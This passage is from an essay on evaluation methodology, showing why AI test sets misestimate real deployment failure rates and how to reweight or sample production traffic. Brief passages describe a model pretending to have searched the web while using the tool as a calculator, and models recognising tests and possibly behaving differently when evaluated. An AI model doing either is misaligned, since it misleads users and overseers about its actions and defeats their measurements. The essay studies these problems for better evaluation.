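*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial for doctors, lists the mistake among its common pitfalls. The proportion of cases in the study does not reflect the actual risk in the population, because investigators usually set that proportion themselves. *Case-Control Studies* adds that when a disease is rare, the odds ratio is a good approximation to the relative risk, which is how many times more likely exposed people are to fall ill. So the study can support the claim that solvent workers have about six times the risk, even if no one knows whether the disease affects one person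 in a thousand or one in a million.

Even the comparison between cases and controls depends on how the researchers chose the controls. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* warns that if the two groups differ systematically in something other than the disease, a study may miss a real association or find a spurious one. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* gives further conditions for reading an odds ratio as a ratio of rates, including that the ratio of risks stays constant over time.

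The parallel with case-control studies is closest for sets of planted failures, where the evaluator decides how many outputs are bad. In AgentChaosBench, the share of faulty traces that a detector catches is a meaningful result, but the 10:1 ratio of faulty to clean traces is not. In the support assistant's test set, the evaluator chose the types of question but not which answers would fail. This is more like recruiting solvent workers and office workers and waiting to see who falls ill. It lets the evaluator estimate the risk within each group, which a case-control study cannot do by itself. The failure rates of 0.1%, 5% and 40% for the individual question types are therefore usable, but the overall 15% is not. Outside information can supply what each design lacks. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* reweights a case-control sample once the prevalence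 is known from elsewhere, and an evaluator can do something similar with a known traffic mix.

### When a comparison between two models survives

Many evaluators don't need a rate. They want to know which of two models is better, and might hope that an unrepresentative test set treats both alike. Suppose the company is considering a new model for its assistant, and the same 3,000 conversations give these results:

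| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents cover the question | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Documents are silent | 5% | 4% |
| Documents contradict each other | 40% | 20% |
| Share of failures in the test set | 15.0% | 8.1% |
| Deployment failure rate, tidy pages | 0.28% | 0.52% |
| Deployment failure rate, neglected pages | 2.8% | 1.9% |

The new model fails about half as often in the test. It would also be the better choice if the pages were neglected, but if they were tidy, it would give nearly twice as many customers an invented rule.

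The difference between the two deployment failure rates, in percentage points, is

R(new) − R(current) = 0.3w₁ − 1w₂ − 20w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shares of covered, silent and contradictory conversations. The new model's large gain on contradictions counts for little when w₃ is 0.1%, while its small loss on covered questions applies to 97% of the traffic. If all three coefficients had been negative, the new model would have been better under any mix. This gives a simple condition: a ranking survives every change of mix if one model does at least as well as the other on every type. Otherwise, the evaluator has to know something about the traffic.

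The test measures covered questions worst, even though they decide the comparison here. One model fails on one in 1,000 of them and the other on four in 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. An evaluator who split the test evenly between the types of question would probably conclude that the two models are equally good on the questions that nearly all customers ask.

Changing the mix of items also affects model rankings on real benchmarks. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) studied pairs of models from different families whose scores were at most one percentage point apart, and rescored them on items that showed little bias towards either family. On four of five benchmarks, the order reversed more often than under comparable random changes. The overall rankings remained stable, which suggests that a moderate change in the items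 mainly reorders models with similar scores. A larger lead, of seven points, reverses in the support assistant example, but there the traffic differs from the test set far more than one selection of benchmark items differs from another.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives further conditions, in a study of *attack success rates*, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. The first condition is that the two rates being compared estimate the same thing. In one published comparison, an attack method scored 0.89 against a rival's 0.31, but it had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the rival was scored on a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

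Their second condition is valid measurement, which includes having a grader whose errors are the same for both systems. The expected share of outputs that a grader flags is

sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

where α is the true share of failures. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each system's outputs, yet it flags 60% of one system's outputs and 46% of the other's. Working backwards, its sensitivity must be 90% on the first system and 76% on the second, with false-positive rates of 30% and 16%. Checking the grader's overall accuracy on each system would not have revealed the problem.

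A comparison can also go wrong if the evaluator used one of the models to choose the inputs. Suppose two assistants each fail on 5% of silent questions, independently of each other, and the evaluator collects the questions on which the older one failed. On this set, the older assistant has failed on 100% of the questions by construction and the newer one fails on about 5%, though they are equally good. In a similar case, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes the lower scores of two earlier models on a set of adversarial prompts as expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

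### Other differences between test and use

A wrong mix is only one of the ways in which a test can depart from use. In terms of the formula for R, there are four:

- The shares of the types are wrong. This is the w's at fault, as in the example of the tidy and neglected pages.
- The conditional rate within a type is wrong, for instance because customers phrase their questions differently from the evaluator. If the assistant fails on 10% of real silent questions instead of 5%, the rate with tidy pages rises from 0.28% to 0.43%.
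- A type is missing altogether. Some customers might paste in a competitor's returns policy and ask the company to match it. If 1% of customers did this instead of asking a covered question, and the assistant invented a rule for 30% of them, the rate with tidy pages would double to 0.58%.
- The model behaves differently because it recognises the test, a problem called evaluation awareness.

Kaur measured how far two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary traffic by comparing them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Part of that difference is expected, because real queries cover many topics and probably don't resemble one another much either. Kaur also notes that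 the comparison covers only ordinary use. A set of harmful requests could be far from ordinary queries and still close to what real attackers send.

Evaluators can also overlook an entire failure mode, and tests for known failures can't measure how often an overlooked one occurs. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model had begun to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's researchers named this "calculator hacking" and added it to the behaviours they track. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, a later model, did it in 35 of every 100,000 replies.

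These departures can bias the result in opposite directions. Too many difficult questions make the test share higher than the real rate, while missing question types or a model that behaves better when tested can make it lower. So even a very hard test doesn't give a safe upper limit on the real rate.

### OpenAI's hard prompts beside its production rates

OpenAI has published enough data to compare a hard test with real use. Its *Challenging Prompts* evaluations use conversations from production traffic in which its existing models did not yet respond well. The prompts are real rather than synthetic, but they are not a random sample. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

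Williams and colleagues at OpenAI list the share of unsafe responses on these prompts beside the rate that the company's graders later found in production. The last column shows the ratios of the two for GPT-5.4.

| Category | Unsafe share on Challenging Prompts | Production rate per 100,000 replies | Test share ÷ production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
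| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

In categories where the test found failures, the share of failures was about 60 to 1,200 times the production rate. The test also ranked the categories in the wrong order. Graphic violence had the second-highest share in the test, well ahead of sexual content, but sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence in production.

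Some failures that never appeared in the test were still recorded in production. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe response to the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, yet in production this failure was three times as common as unsafe replies about self-harm, which did appear in the test. For extremism, the test share was 0.0% for all four models that Williams and colleagues compared, while the production rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. The production rates in these two categories are low enough that a grader's false alarms could account for a good part of them. In the seven other categories, false alarms would inflate the production rate, so the true gap between the test share and the production rate would be larger than the measured one.

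Another test of the same model suggests that the gap comes from the choice of prompts and not from the extra safeguards that surround the model in production. Before release, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 without those safeguards on conversations broadly representative of recent traffic. It produced disallowed violent content in about 13 of 100,000 replies, close to the 13.7 later found in production and far below 16.9%.

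No single factor converts the test shares into real-world rates. The median of the seven non-zero ratios is 276. Dividing the test shares by 276 would put graphic violence at 61 per 100,000 replies, four and a half times too high, and sexual content at 24, four and a half times too low. Non-violent wrongdoing has a test share of zero, so its estimated rate would be zero with any factor.

A separate factor for each category does not solve the problem, because the factor also changes from one model to the next. For hate, it was about 1,026 for GPT-5, 418 for GPT-5.1, 118 for GPT-5.2 and 146 for GPT-5.4. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the test share fell by half, from 11.7% to 5.7%, even though the production rate more than tripled, from 11.4 to 39.0 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues also tried a more flexible method, fitting a curve for each category to the results of earlier models, but for non-violent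 wrongdoing it predicted 0.7 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 11.4.

The formula explains why the factor moves. If vᵢ is the share of type i in the test set, the ratio of the test share to the deployment failure rate is

(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₙfₙ) / (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)

The f's appear in both sums but with different weights, so they don't cancel, and the ratio depends on the model even if the test set and the traffic stay the same. With tidy pages, the ratio is 53 for the support company's current model and 16 for the new one. Except by coincidence, a factor measured on one model carries over to another only if the new model's conditional rates are all the same multiple of the old model's.

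OpenAI nevertheless uses a fixed factor for the bias test in the GPT-5.4 system card. The test gives a model more than 600 prompts that include a user's name, and grades harmful differences between the responses to typically male and typically female names. OpenAI chose prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown a lot of bias, and intended them to be ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. It then divides each new model's score by ten and reports the result, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4, as the expected difference in use. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the ranking of the models. But the factor is based on how the prompts were chosen, and the calculation includes no check that it still holds for a model several generations later.

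### What a high share does establish

Developers of stress tests could fairly reply that they never set out to measure frequency. Williams and colleagues say that one of the main purposes of evaluations before release is to study situations that are very unlikely to occur in production. The GPT-6 Astra system card states that its results for users under 18, which come from difficult cases, "should not be interpreted as estimates of how frequently these behaviors occur". A test that included hard cases only as often as they occur in real traffic would need an enormous number of conversations to reveal anything about them.

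A single case in a stress test can show that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure would wrongly report a reproducible failure 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 100. A test that finds no failure hardly changes those odds, because a model capable of a rare failure will usually pass too.

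A high share of failures tells an evaluator more than a single failure, because it shows that the model fails regularly on inputs of that kind. The evaluator can rephrase the prompts to check whether the failures depend on wording. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this for prompts that lead a model to choose the wrong kind of behaviour. It took the top 45 prompts from each of its searches, wrote 20 variants of each and sampled 100 responses to each variant. The failure rate fell only slightly, so the failures did not depend on the exact phrasing.

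A high conditional rate can also put a lower bound on the deployment failure rate, because R can't be smaller than any one of its terms. If the company's staff can show that at least 1% of conversations touch on contradictory pages, and the 40% failure rate holds for those conversations, then the assistant is inventing rules in at least 0.4% of all conversations, regardless of how often it fails in the rest.

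The ordinary traffic mix matters less when people seek out the failure. If a customer finds that asking about two conflicting pages tends to produce a generous refund and posts the wording on a forum, the share of such questions may be far above 0.1% by the next day. The 40% is the relevant number for an attacker who can use the same wording every time, and for failures so harmful that a developer would want to prevent them however rare they are.

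For ordinary failures, though, frequency affects what to repair first. Contradictory pages cause 400 of the 451 failures in the test set, but the benefit of fixing them depends on how well the company maintains its pages. If the pages are neglected, removing the contradictions is the priority, because it would prevent up to 71% of the invented rules that customers encounter. If the pages are tidy, it would prevent at most 14%. The company would do better in that case to write down the missing policies, because questions the documents don't answer cause just over half of the failures.

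## Comparing a test set with real traffic and reweighting it

With a sample of real conversations, the company could measure how much the mix of conversations in its test set differs from real traffic, and correct the test's overall failure rate for that difference.

### Measuring the difference

The *total variation distance* compares the share of each type in the test set, vᵢ, with its share in the traffic, wᵢ:

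D = ½ (|v₁ − w₁| + |v₂ − w₂| + … + |vₙ − wₙ|)

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no type in common. A third of the support assistant's test conversations belong to each type. If the pages are tidy, the real shares are 97%, 2.9% and 0.1%, and the distance is 0.64, which means 64% of the test conversations would have to change type for the mixes to match. For neglected pages the distance is 0.47.

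If the conditional failure rates hold in real use, the test's share of failures can differ from the deployment failure rate by at most the distance D times the gap between the highest and lowest conditional rates. For tidy pages, this limit is 0.64 × 39.9, or about 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 15 points. If the assistant failed equally often on every type, even a large distance would cause no error.

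Some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also compares shares and runs from 0 to 1 when measured in bits. Either measure needs a baseline, because two random samples of the same traffic will differ slightly by chance.

An evaluator can also mix equal numbers of real and constructed conversations and use a classifier or a language model to tell them apart. Guessing is right 50% of the time. The best possible accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where D is calculated over whole conversations instead of types. With tidy pages, a classifier given only each conversation's type could already reach 82%.

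This test is sensitive to differences that may not matter. If every constructed conversation began with "Hello", a classifier could be right every time, even though the greeting had no effect on refund rules. Accuracy near 50% isn't conclusive either, because the classifier may be poor. *MIMESIS* (2026), which presents a model that imitates users, shows that the choice of measure can change the result. The strongest general-purpose models matched people's writing style more closely than the paper's model did, but a judge found its conversations harder to tell from human ones, though they were still far from indistinguishable.

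Finally, the evaluator should list the types that occur in the traffic but not in the test set, with their shares. A rare missing type, such as 1% of customers pasting in a competitor's returns policy, barely changes the distance but can change the failure rate a lot. The list will be incomplete if the sample is small. A type that makes up 0.3% of traffic has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 real conversations.

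### Generated questions and real ones

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) applied all of these checks except the classifier to a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents. For comparison, 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the topic shares was 0.203 bits. Random subsets of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 bits on average, so the small number of student questions doesn't explain the gap.

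The chatbot first searches for relevant pages, and Kucia and Gawlik tested three versions of that search. The right page was among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions but only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. A rule that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, as good as the best of the three. (The rule has an advantage, since Kucia and Gawlik chose the five pages from the same questions.)

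The generated questions also favoured the wrong version. The slowest version, which took eight times as long as the fastest, led by about five points on the generated questions but had no lead on the students' questions.

These scores cover only 165 of the students' questions. No single page answered the other 157, often because they needed live or personal information. The generated set contained no such questions, so it couldn't test whether the chatbot would respond that it had no answer. The survey also only approximates real traffic. Kucia and Gawlik removed duplicate questions, so real traffic is probably even more concentrated on a few topics.

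Other comparisons of search queries differ on how much the wording matters. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also finds that real queries are shorter than generated ones. The most common word was "what" in the real queries and "the" in the generated ones. But in *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026), which covers searches for things people only vaguely remember, generated queries gave results comparable to the originals on almost every measure. A model wrote these queries about the same 100 Wikipedia articles as the originals, so the topics matched by design.

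Fixing the topics may also help to preserve rankings. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had models write questions about passages that already had human-written questions. The two sets of questions ranked the tested models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though the correlation between accuracy scores was lower, at 0.74. However, *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five models inside systems that search documents before answering, and found that human and generated questions produced substantially different rankings. On some datasets the rank correlation was negative. A company that uses generated questions to choose a model should therefore check its choice on some real ones.

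### Simulated users

Evaluators often have a second language model play the customer, because a single question can't show how an assistant handles a customer who leaves out the order number or loses patience.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this substitution on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, then had 31 simulators play the same customers with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. An evaluator who relied on those simulators would have estimated a failure rate of about 22% instead of 36%.

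Zhou and colleagues say that the simulators create an "easy mode". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and complain less.

Simulated users can also make success rates too low. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people gave rates below the human rate of 63.6%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following their assigned role. In a small trial with GPT-5-mini, a prompt based on the observed differences made some habits more human, but the simulator's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Their participants were paid to play a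 role, so even the human rate may differ from the rate with real customers.

The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same assistant on 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks, grouped by how often the assistant had succeeded with a simulated customer. With people in the US, the assistant succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of the difference between the simulated and human results probably comes from the small number of simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 31% has a 16% chance of failing five times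 in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A breakdown of traffic only by topic would not capture this difference.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, directly measured how simulated users' behaviour differs from that of real users. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and gave each user's goal to 24 user simulators. A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, for example how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions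 into 500 clusters and compared each cluster's share among real and simulated users.

For coding, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two groups of real users was 0.028, while the closest simulator's divergence from real users was 0.246. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411. The simulators had the same goals as the real users, so the gap comes from how they pursued those goals. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, so an evaluator who measured only similarity of wording would have missed the gap.

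A test set can match real traffic on one visible feature and still differ on others. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat users averaged 4.3 messages of 113 words each. A simulator with a limit on conversation length wrote a similar number of messages, 4.5, but they averaged only 92 words.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted failures can differ from natural ones in kind as well as number. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) tested whether AI agents could trace a wrong figure in a database to its source. They planted faults such as duplicate records and renamed columns, then compared the results with those for real incidents.

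The total variation distance between the fault types in the planted and real sets was 1.0. The real incidents were almost all logic errors, where a query ran properly but did not do what its author intended, while the planted faults were mostly structural. Even so, the models ranked in the same order on planted and real faults, both in the first comparison and in a later one with newer models. The table shows how often each model identified the right source.

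| Comparison | Model | Planted faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| First | GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| First | GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |
| Later | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| Later | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 41% | 5% |
| Later | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The evidence for a stable ranking is weak. The first comparison had 258 runs on planted faults and 60 on real ones, and those 60 came from only ten incidents. The later one had 128 planted runs and 39 or 40 real runs per model. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

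GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28 points higher on real incidents than on the test set, and DeepSeek scored 36 points lower. Reweighting the test set could not have predicted these changes, because it can only change the shares of types that the test set contains, and a distance of 1.0 means that the test set and the real incidents have no types in common.

In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) tried to make planted failures resemble natural ones from the start. They showed a language model real Java bugs with their repairs and had it write new ones in the same style. After validation, they had 4,275 pairs of faulty and repaired methods (short units of code), compared with 170 real pairs.

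Eslamloo and Roy then compared the faulty methods with a reference set of 157 real methods on seven measures of size and structure, including the number of lines and the depth of nesting. The differences were all negligible by a standard threshold. But they had left out 13 of the largest real methods because the model couldn't reproduce methods of that size. When they included those methods, all seven measures showed a statistically detectable difference. A fidelity check is less informative if its reference set excludes the cases the generator handles worst.

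Although the generated and real methods matched overall, they also differed within types of bug. Generated methods with one kind of text-indexing error had a median of 170 tokens, compared with 233 for the real ones. Eslamloo and Roy counted common programming constructs within each type of bug and found 11 significant differences among 85 comparisons. In all 11, the generated code had fewer of the construct than the real code. These constructs were mostly unrelated to the bug, so the model had copied the bug better than the ordinary code around it.

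The support company's planted conversations could have the same weakness. A generated customer asks about the refund, while a real one may also complain about the courier and paste in half an email. An evaluator who compares only the refund question won't notice that the generated conversations lack this extra material.

### When the model recognises the test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by asking separate copies of the model to classify complete records as tests or real use, and by having monitors search the model's reasoning for two kinds of remark.

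| Measure | Traditional tests | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen or graded | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the production conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. When Williams and colleagues instead had the model write new replies to real past conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

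The detector's results show that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, but not that it did so while taking the test. In the coding and mathematics tests, the monitors found no reasoning about being in an alignment test, although the detector identified nearly all of the records as tests. The alignment tests are more worrying, because the monitors judged that remarks about being tested affected the model's decisions more often there than in the replayed conversations. The monitors would also miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.2 is several releases old, so current models may have quite different rates.

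Evaluation awareness distorts the conditional failure rates, so a better mix of test items can't correct for it. For the support assistant, the simplest precaution is to give the test conversations the same instructions, tools and message format as the company's real ones.

### Reweighting

If the conditional rates are sound and only the mix is wrong, the evaluator can replace the test set's shares with the real ones:

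1. Draw a random sample of production traffic and sort it into the types used in the test set, with an extra category for anything that doesn't fit.
2. Calculate each type's share of the sample.
3. Put the shares and the test's conditional failure rates into the formula for R.
4. Attach an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the rates and the shares.

For the support assistant with tidy pages, this gives

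0.97 × 0.1% + 0.029 × 5% + 0.001 × 40% = 0.28%

The first term is based on a single failure in 1,000 conversations. The exact 95% interval for that failure rate runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. At the upper limit, covered questions alone would contribute 0.54%, about twice the whole estimate.

A common approximation takes the distance from each type's rate to its upper limit, multiplies it by the type's share of traffic, and squares the result. The square root of the sum of these squares is the distance from the overall estimate to its upper limit, and the same calculation with the lower limits gives the lower end. Adding up the upper limits instead would exaggerate the uncertainty, since all three rates are unlikely to be at their limits together. Here the interval is 0.18% to 0.73%, or about 1,800 to 7,300 invented rules a month, which is a fourfold range even with 3,000 test conversations.

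This interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the shares. Suppose the company had estimated them by sorting 1,000 real conversations by hand and found only one that touched on contradictory pages. The share of that type could then be as high as 0.56%, and the type would contribute 0.22% instead of 0.04%.

An automatic classifier could sort all the traffic, but its errors can matter even more. If it wrongly put 1% of the other conversations into the contradictory type, that type's measured share would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%. That error alone would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.28% to 0.68%.

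### How many test items each type needs

An equal split between the types is wasteful when one of them makes up 97% of the traffic. The most precise estimate for a fixed number of test items comes from *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It makes the number of items in each type proportional to

wᵢ √(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ))

The square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result. A type therefore gets more items if it is common or if its results are hard to predict. The table applies the formula to 3,000 test conversations.

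| Conversation type | Equal split | Best split, tidy pages | Best split, neglected pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents cover the question | 1,000 | 2,455 (82%) | 920 (31%) |
| Documents are silent | 1,000 | 506 (17%) | 1,189 (40%) |
| Documents contradict each other | 1,000 | 39 (1%) | 891 (30%) |

For tidy pages, the best split reduces the standard error from 0.099 to 0.068 percentage points. An equal split would need about 6,300 conversations to do as well. For neglected pages, an equal split is already close to the best one. So the evaluator needs at least a rough idea of the traffic before building the test set.

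The formula also needs the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. An evaluator can estimate them from a small pilot, but the estimate may be poor for a rare failure. The best share for covered questions would be 59% if their true failure rate were 0.01%, and 91% if it were 0.5%. If a pilot found no failures in the most common type, the formula would assign that type no items. It is safer to assume a small non-zero rate and set a minimum for each type.

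The best split for estimating the overall rate would include only 39 contradictory conversations, which would yield about 16 invented rules. That is too few to learn much about what triggers these failures or how reliably a detector catches them, so the company would do better to keep a separate set for studying them.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the test items of each type resemble the real conversations of that type. This assumption did not hold for the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik found that the search performed significantly worse on them than on the generated questions even after controlling for topic, and that it did worse in six of the seven largest shared topics. Reweighting the generated questions by topic would therefore have left much of the error in place.

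Using finer types can help. For example, the company could divide covered questions into short and long ones, or into first messages and later ones. But each division leaves fewer test items per type, which widens the interval. The company could also take the wording of the test items from real conversations and keep the fictional policies, so that the labels remain certain.

The calculation also assumes that no type is missing. The extra category in the first step shows how much this could matter. If 1% of the traffic doesn't fit any type, the test doesn't measure how often the assistant fails on it. That failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so with tidy pages the overall estimate could range from 0.28% to 1.28%, before sampling error. Reporting that range is more honest than dropping the unsorted conversations, because dropping them assumes that the assistant fails on them at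 the average rate.

Shares also go out of date. For example, customers may ask different questions after Christmas. If the evaluator has kept the conditional rates separate, they can recalculate the estimate from new shares without running the test again.

### Fitting past scores to past rates

A developer that has already released several models can try to avoid sorting traffic altogether. It can compare each earlier model's test score with the failure rate later observed in production, and use the relationship to predict the rate for a new model. Williams and colleagues did this for nine categories of unsafe content, using OpenAI's hard prompts and three earlier models. For each category they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

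log(production rate) = α × log(test share) + β

If α is 1, this divides the test share by a fixed factor. Other values let the production rate rise more slowly or quickly than the test share. A small adjustment to the counts keeps the logarithm finite when a test finds no failures.

Three models per category are too few to fit such a line reliably. Two points determine a line, which leaves only one to show how far the results scatter around it. A 95% confidence interval for the slope would extend 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 in a large sample.

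The line for sexual content even slopes downwards, with a fitted slope of about −1. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the hard prompts, while their production rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.1 therefore had the highest failure rate in the test but the lowest in production. When GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the prompts, the line predicted that its production rate would fall to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes downwards.

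The fit rests on even less evidence when a test finds no failures. All three earlier models scored zero on extremism, so the slope depended on the adjustment to the counts rather than on observed failures. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 4.6. The forecast was also far too low for non-violent wrongdoing, where the earlier models scored between 7.7% and 16.3% and the line had to extend down to GPT-5.4's score of zero.

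In the other seven categories, the forecasts were within a factor of about two. A developer could have done as well without any test by assuming that GPT-5.4 would repeat GPT-5.2's production rate. That assumption gives a closer forecast in five of the nine categories, and its worst error is about fivefold, compared with at least thirtyfold for the fitted lines.

Fitting the lines to more models would make them more reliable, and using a single slope for all categories might also help. But the fit would still assume that test and production rates are related in the same way for every model, although both the models and their users change. A company releasing its first assistant can't use this method because it has no earlier production rates to fit.

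## Measuring the rate in production traffic

Once customers are using the support assistant, the company can measure its deployment failure rate directly, by taking a random sample of real conversations and counting the invented refund rules. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the unit to count, such as the reply, the conversation or the customer.
2. Define which traffic is eligible, and record how much this leaves out.
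3. Draw a uniform random sample, in which every eligible unit has the same chance of selection.
4. Grade the whole sample by one written rule.
5. Correct the result for the grader's errors.
6. Report the rate with its interval, the dates and the exclusions.

With tidy pages, the assistant invents a rule in 0.282% of conversations. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 28 of these, which gives a 95% interval of 0.19% to 0.40%. If a person needs three minutes to check a conversation against the policy documents, checking the sample takes 500 hours. A company will therefore be tempted to use a language model as the grader, and correcting for the model's mistakes is the hardest of the six steps.

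### The same failures in different units

Suppose the million monthly conversations average five replies each and come from 400,000 customers. Suppose also that each of the 2,820 failed conversations contains one invented rule and involves a different customer. The assistant then fails in 0.056% of replies, in 0.28% of conversations and for 0.71% of customers. The customer rate also depends on the period measured, because more customers will encounter at least one invented rule in a year than in a month.

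OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates in two units for how often users show signs of distress.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. In the second row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The gap would be wider if both figures used the same definition.

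The unit can also change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI measured factual errors in ChatGPT's production traffic and found that 12.7% of claims by its o3 model were wrong, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking, a fall of 65%. The share of responses with at least one major error fell by 78%, from 22.0% to 4.8%.

Some failures only appear when a whole conversation is examined. OpenAI notes in a later post that signs of risk can be spread across several messages. For example, the support assistant might promise to pass a customer to a member of staff and never do it, although each reply looks fine by itself.

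### Which conversations count

The *sampling frame* is the list of units from which the sample comes. The support company would probably leave out its own staff's test conversations and automated spam, but other exclusions can change the result. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) started with the roughly 1.04 million conversations in WildChat and kept the 478,498 in English. They then removed immediate refusals, along with adversarial, explicit and unclassifiable conversations, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. Most of the refusals followed invalid input, but an unjustified refusal is a failure, so removing all immediate refusals could lower the measured rate.

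The sample has to be drawn at random from within the frame. Conversations that customers have rated or complained about can be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, the worrying ones received more approval than average, so a search through complaints would have missed many of them.

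A uniform sample of conversations also gives frequent customers more weight than occasional ones. To estimate the share of customers affected, the company should sample customers and grade all their conversations from the period.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

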